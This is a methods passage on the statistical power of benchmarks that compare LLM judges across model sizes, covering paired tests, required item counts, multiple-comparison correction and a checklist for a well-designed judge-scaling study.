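When two judges see the same items, they are usually both right or both wrong, and those items don't help to show which judge is better. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the items on which exactly one judge is right. Suppose this happens on 20% of items and the larger judge is 3 percentage points more accurate overall. Then the larger judge alone is right on 11.5% of items, and the smaller judge alone is right on 8.5%.

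On LLMBar's 419 items, those shares come to about 48 and 36. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance nearly one time in five if the judges were equally good. The number of items needed to detect a gain g, when exactly one judge is right on a share d of items, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d/g².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (80% power). With d = 0.20 and g = 0.03, n is about 1,740. With 419 items, the chance of detecting the 3-point gain is only about 28%, and the smallest gain a study could reliably detect is about 6 points. Qwen3 gained roughly that much on LLMBar between 4 and 32 billion parameters, so the benchmark is barely large enough to confirm the gain. An unpaired test, in which each judge sees different items, would be even less sensitive. It would need about 3,550 items per judge if the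 judges were right on 70% and 73% of them.

These calculations treat items as independent, which they often aren't. The 2,586 criteria in Sanayei's test come from 100 episodes, about 26 each, and one mistake about an episode may lead a judge to get several of its criteria wrong. Small benchmarks can also make a modest result look precise. Kwok's method, which chooses among five attempts by GPT-5.5, raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%, or three more tasks out of 89.

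Testing many steps on a ladder makes false alarms more likely. Yang's team made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models. If no model were better than its neighbour and the tests were independent, there would still be a 60% chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. The team used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Detecting a 3-point gain at the 0.05/18 threshold would take about 3,260 items instead of 1,740. Choosing one main comparison in advance, such as the smallest model against the largest, avoids most of that increase.

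Adding test items can't make up for having too few model sizes. If size had no effect and the models' scores fell in random order, the scores of three models would still rise with size one time in six, and those of five models one time in 120. Three scores also can't show whether accuracy is levelling off or one model had better training. Repeating the ladder in another model family helps more than adding items, because another developer's models are unlikely to have the same accidents of training at the same sizes.

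### A clean ladder

A study that avoided most of these problems would follow these rules:

- Use at least five models from one release of one family, with the same post-training, and repeat the test in a second family. Run each model with thinking off and then on.
- Store the candidate answers in advance and show every model the same pools, with the same evidence and prompts. Include weak and strong solvers, and some from other families, so that self-preference doesn't favour one rung.
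- Show every comparison in both orders, and report how often each judge is right in both as well as its flip rate.
- Have each model solve the same problems twice without seeing candidates, to show how well it would select by re-solving alone.
- Give every model the same token limit, high enough that few replies reach it, and publish the number of tokens and the computation each one used.
- Publish every raw reply, including unreadable and unfinished ones, and the rule for scoring them.
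- Choose the main comparison and the number of items before running the test.

With five models and 1,740 pairs, each from a different problem, this would take 17,400 judgments and 17,400 solutions for each family and thinking setting.
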